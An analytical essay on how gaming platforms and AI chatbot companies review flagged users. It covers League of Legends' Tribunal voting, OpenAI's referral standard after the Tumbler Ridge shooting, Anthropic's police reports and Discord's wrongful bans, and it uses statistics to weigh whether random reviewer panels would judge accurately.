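In Xbox's Enforcement United, which Microsoft launched in 2013, volunteers judged whether content such as a player's chosen name broke the rules. Software combined their votes, taking each volunteer's reliability into account, and could act on the result or escalate the case to staff. Judging a name is simpler than judging suspected cheating and better suited to a vote, because it takes seconds and needs little context.

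League of Legends' Tribunal, which opened in May 2011, dealt with much vaguer offences, such as verbal abuse and deliberately dying to help the other team. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes how it worked. A player's case went to the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches. Reviewers saw up to five of the reported matches, chosen at random, including the chat, scores and complaints but not the players' names. A majority vote decided the case.

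The reviewers were experienced players who volunteered, and they could skip difficult cases, so the juries were not simple random draws. Riot limited how many cases a person could judge each day and set a minimum time for each decision. Game Developer reported at launch that reviewers who voted with the majority would earn in-game currency and that Riot's staff would audit the system. Blackburn and Kwak value the reward, which Riot later dropped, at about two cents a vote.

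These juries were far larger than the panels of three to a dozen discussed so far. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) put them at 100 to 150 voters in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*. Blackburn and Kwak estimated 187.5 votes per case, but they divided Riot's total of 105 million votes by the estimated number of punished players, which left out players the Tribunal had pardoned. They also collected records of 1.46 million cases, which would imply only about 72 votes per case if Riot's total covers all of them.

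Riot's Jeffrey Lin said in 2013 that the Tribunal agreed with the company's staff about 80% of the time, and that the staff were less lenient. Comparing verdicts with staff decisions is a better check than measuring agreement among jurors, but 80% is not impressive here, because the Tribunal punished about 84% of the accused in Kwak and colleagues' data. If the staff punished at least as many, a jury that punished everyone would have agreed with them at least 84% of the time. The Tribunal's record may be better than this suggests if staff mainly checked difficult cases.

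Bad luck in the choice of jurors can't explain most of the disagreement either. If each reviewer were right only 60% of the time but erred independently, a majority vote of 101 reviewers would be right about 98% of the time. The Tribunal's reviewers must have either shared many mistakes or applied a different standard from the staff. Lin's remark about leniency suggests a different standard, and adding more votes would not have removed that difference.

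Standards also seem to have differed between regions. Reviewers pardoned 17.1% of reports of offensive language and verbal abuse in South Korea, 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. Kwak and colleagues attribute the differences to culture, although the reported behaviour may also have differed.

Riot also pointed to players' behaviour after the verdict, which improved for half of those punished, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends Reveals Tribunal Statistics to Punish or Pardon Reported Players* (2011). This can't show that the verdicts were right, because a wrongly punished player who had behaved well all along could be counted as a success.

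Blackburn and Kwak trained software to predict the Tribunal's verdicts and suggested that it could replace the reviewers with no real loss of accuracy. The software distinguished punished players from pardoned ones with an AUC of 0.80, which they compared with the Tribunal's 80% agreement with staff. These figures aren't comparable, because an AUC is not a share of correct verdicts, and this one measures agreement with the Tribunal rather than with staff. Even if the software matched the Tribunal on 80% of cases, and the Tribunal matched staff on 80%, the software would match staff on only 68% if the two sets of disagreements were unrelated. The software was better at finding players whom the Tribunal would pardon by an overwhelming majority (an AUC of 0.88), so it might have been more useful for clearing easy cases before the vote.

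Riot eventually closed the Tribunal. Kotaku Australia summarises Lin's three reasons: it only punished players, it was too slow for offenders to connect the penalty with what they had done, and it was available only in English. The third reason is hard to reconcile with the more than 220,000 cases that Blackburn and Kwak collected from South Korea, where most of the chat was in Korean.

Lin's first reason was that reviewers saw only examples of bad behaviour, which Lin believed had biased them towards punishment, although the staff were even stricter. Riot could have measured that bias, and perhaps reduced it, by including ordinary players as hidden test cases, as Overwatch did.

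## Systems in use: staff review of flagged chatbot conversations and accounts

Chatbot companies sometimes have to decide whether a flagged conversation is serious enough to report to the police. People can die if a company misses a real threat, but a mistaken report can send armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff make these decisions. No public account describes either company choosing reviewers at random or counting their votes, so their record is only indirect evidence about panels. But it shows that trained reviewers can disagree about the same conversation, and that the standard they apply can affect the decision as much as how well they read it.

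### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers decided that she had broken the usage rules. They also considered whether to tell the police, but OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer her.

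OpenAI upheld the flag, but its staff disagreed about what to do next. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the suspect had over several days described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to act. Some thought the police should know. Others doubted that the case met the standard for a report, according to Financial Express's summary of the Journal's reporting, and the company's leaders decided against making one.

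British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, gives a different account. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the province's claim that the reviewers concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the leaders refused. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) points out that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its account isn't independent confirmation.

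If nearly all the reviewers wanted a referral, almost any voting threshold would have produced one, and a panel would have helped only if the leaders couldn't overrule it. If the reviewers were split, the threshold could have decided the outcome. For example, if half of a large pool of reviewers would have voted to tell the police, a randomly drawn panel of five would refer the account 81% of the time with a threshold of two votes, 50% with three, and 19% with four.

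Nobody has published how many of the dozen employees took each side, and outsiders can't easily judge the case themselves. Provincial officials asked to see the conversations and OpenAI refused, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

The attack is also weak evidence of how accurate OpenAI's reviewers are. An unknown number of other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody, and the public learned of this decision only because an attack followed. One attacker among ten unreported cases would suggest a much higher miss rate than one among ten thousand.

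### How the referral standard changed

An OpenAI spokeswoman said that a referral in June 2025 required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI usually makes about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's summary of a later Journal report.

Mint also describes a summer 2025 meeting where staff reviewed around ten cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company warned of the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who role-played shooting classmates for hours and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun.

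The Texas teenager has not attacked anyone, as far as OpenAI's employees know, but the outcome alone can't prove whether the decision was right. If a conversation like that implies a 5% chance of an attack, a referral may well be justified even though no attack would follow 19 times out of 20. The investigators and lawyers may have agreed about the chance of an attack but disagreed about how much risk justifies a police visit.

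O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 set out a looser standard. Reviewers still look for an imminent and credible risk, but they no longer require the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

That last claim is hard to assess because OpenAI already knew what the user had done. A better test would be to give old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. Canada's AI minister said OpenAI had agreed to re-examine previously flagged cases under the new standard, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). If OpenAI re-examines the cases and publishes the results, outsiders will learn how many decisions the new standard reverses.

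OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and dismiss the flag, act on it or escalate it.
3. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a longer investigation with structured criteria, and experts help with the hard ones.
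4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The company doesn't give the number of people who decide at each stage or explain how they settle disagreements.

Referrals have since risen sharply. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 in that quarter. At the old rate, that many would have taken about seven to thirteen years. The looser standard probably explains much of the increase, but more users or more sensitive detection could also have contributed.

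OpenAI credits its referrals with disrupting violent plots, but it has not published how many led to arrests or how many turned out to be mistaken. One of the two examples it gives is the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. A court has not yet decided whether he meant it. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

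A looser standard will also catch more harmless people. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown made this point in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), citing parents who came under suspicion over bath-time photos of their own children.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic reported at least three users to the authorities between August and November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* covers two American cases, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) covers a Korean one.

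| Date of chat | What the user wrote to Claude | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August, San Francisco | Had bought an AR-15 rifle and threatened Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest or charge |
| 26 September, Florida | Would "shoot up" the sheriff's office | Felony charge |
| 24 November, South Korea | Would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Police searched his home, found no explosives and judged that there was no danger |

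Business Today reports that in the Florida case, Claude's safety systems flagged the message and a human reviewer judged the threat credible. Tom's Hardware refers to a review team, so it isn't clear whether one person or several made the decision.

These outcomes can't be used to score the reviewers. The Korean man did write the threat, so the flag was right in that sense, even if he was never going to act on it. The Florida charge is for making a written threat, so a conviction would not show that an attack was coming. If a police visit stops an attack, the case may later look like a false alarm.

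Two of the three threats were against Anthropic or its chief executive, so the company's employees were judging threats to their own workplace. Reviewers from outside the company would have less personal reason to err on the side of reporting. Anthropic has not explained which criteria led it to refer the Korean conversation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI*.

### Discord's wrongful bans

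In July 2026, the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts, some 8,200 of them since May and another 200 in a single weekend. Its software had misidentified harmless images, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories, as known harmful material. Yet Discord also said that staff always review flagged content before the company acts.

According to the explanation quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), staff reviewed the accounts and cleared them. Discord meant to pause uploads during the review, but a bug banned the accounts instead and kept the bans in place after the reviewers dismissed the flags.

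The 8,400 bans are therefore not evidence that Discord's reviewers were inaccurate, because the same people would have been locked out even if every verdict had been correct. A service can catch this kind of failure by regularly checking that accounts match its reviewers' verdicts, which would have exposed Discord's problem in May. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI's ban was correct but had little effect, because the attacker used a second account that the company discovered only after her name became public.

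### What companies would have to publish

To let outsiders judge how accurate its reviewers are, or how accurate a panel of them would be, a company would need to publish:

- the number of conversations it screened and flagged, and the number of flags that reviewers upheld, dismissed or referred to the police
- how many people judged each case, how they voted before any discussion, and how many votes a referral required
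- reviewers' results on test cases with known answers, separately for right and wrong flags, including how often several reviewers made the same mistake
- the results of a second review of randomly chosen dismissed flags
- what investigators later established about each referral

Even the second review of dismissed flags might find no missed threats. If one dismissed flag in 1,000 concerned a real attacker, a sample of 1,000 would contain no such flags 37% of the time. Hidden test cases are a more practical way to estimate how many threats reviewers miss, but few realistic cases exist, and reviewers would recognise any that had been in the news.

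OpenAI publishes almost no data on its staff's reviews of flagged conversations and accounts. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The page omits the number of police referrals for violence and reviewers' error rates. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to particular figures. Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), published soon after the Tumbler Ridge attack, the law professor Michael Geist argued for more openness of this kind rather than more police reporting.

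Social media companies publish more, but their figures don't show how accurately staff judge flagged activity either. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% moderation accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. If accuracy means the share of removals that were correct, about 220,000 removals were wrong. Like Meta's precision figure, TikTok's combines very different kinds of violation.

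Error rates look much higher in appeals, which cover only the decisions that users contested. Maynard calculates that the largest platforms in the EU reversed 39.1% of the user complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, sided with users in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases where it could see the content, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. If users appeal one decision in 100 and win 39% of the time, the confirmed mistakes amount to 0.4% of all decisions.

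Appeals are even less informative about chatbot referrals. Someone whose flag reviewers wrongly dismissed has no reason to appeal, and someone the company reported may not know until the police arrive. Outside review of bans is also difficult because platforms rarely supply the content behind account suspensions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

### Would random panels suit private conversations?

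Privacy is one objection to having volunteers review conversations. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and the woman in the Florida case said she had used Claude as a diary. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but confidentiality would be hard to enforce on a changing group of volunteers.

A company could instead draw each panel from a vetted pool and have its members vote one at a time. If a referral must be unanimous, the review can stop at the first vote to dismiss. If reviewers judge independently and are right 80% of the time, an innocent user's conversation would be read by about 1.25 people on average instead of five.

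As in the running example, though, a unanimous panel would miss most real threats. A company more worried about missing an attacker might require only two votes out of five, which would catch 99% of the correct flags. But clearing an innocent person would then take four votes to dismiss, and an average of 4.3 people would read that person's conversation. The panel would also refer more innocent people to the police, so a low threshold reduces innocent people's privacy with both the reviewers and the police.

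Lack of expertise is a harder problem for lay panels. Threat assessment depends on knowing how people talk before they attack, and reviewers can't look up the answer as they might for a news story. The experiments in which crowds came close to fact-checkers are therefore a poor guide to how well lay panels would assess threats. Canada's government seems to prefer experts. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, the government's talks with OpenAI reportedly centred on having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

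Randomly drawn panels don't have to consist of laypeople. OpenAI could draw three of its own trained reviewers at random for each difficult case and record their votes before they discuss it. This would produce the missing data on disagreement between reviewers at little extra cost. Laypeople have a better claim to help set the standard than to judge individual cases, because behavioural experts are not specially qualified to decide how much privacy to give up for safety. A citizens' panel could set the standard, and trained reviewers could apply it.

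The last objection is that panels are slow. If someone is already on the way to a school, even an hour's wait for a fifth vote could be too long. In the known cases, however, a few hours would probably have made little difference. Anthropic told the San Francisco police four days after the threat to its chief executive, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI* (2026). In the Korean case it reportedly contacted the FBI immediately, but eight days passed before officers searched the man's home. Eight months passed between OpenAI's flag and the Tumbler Ridge attack. A company could let any single reviewer report an immediate danger and send less urgent cases to a panel, but more of the urgent reports would then be mistaken.
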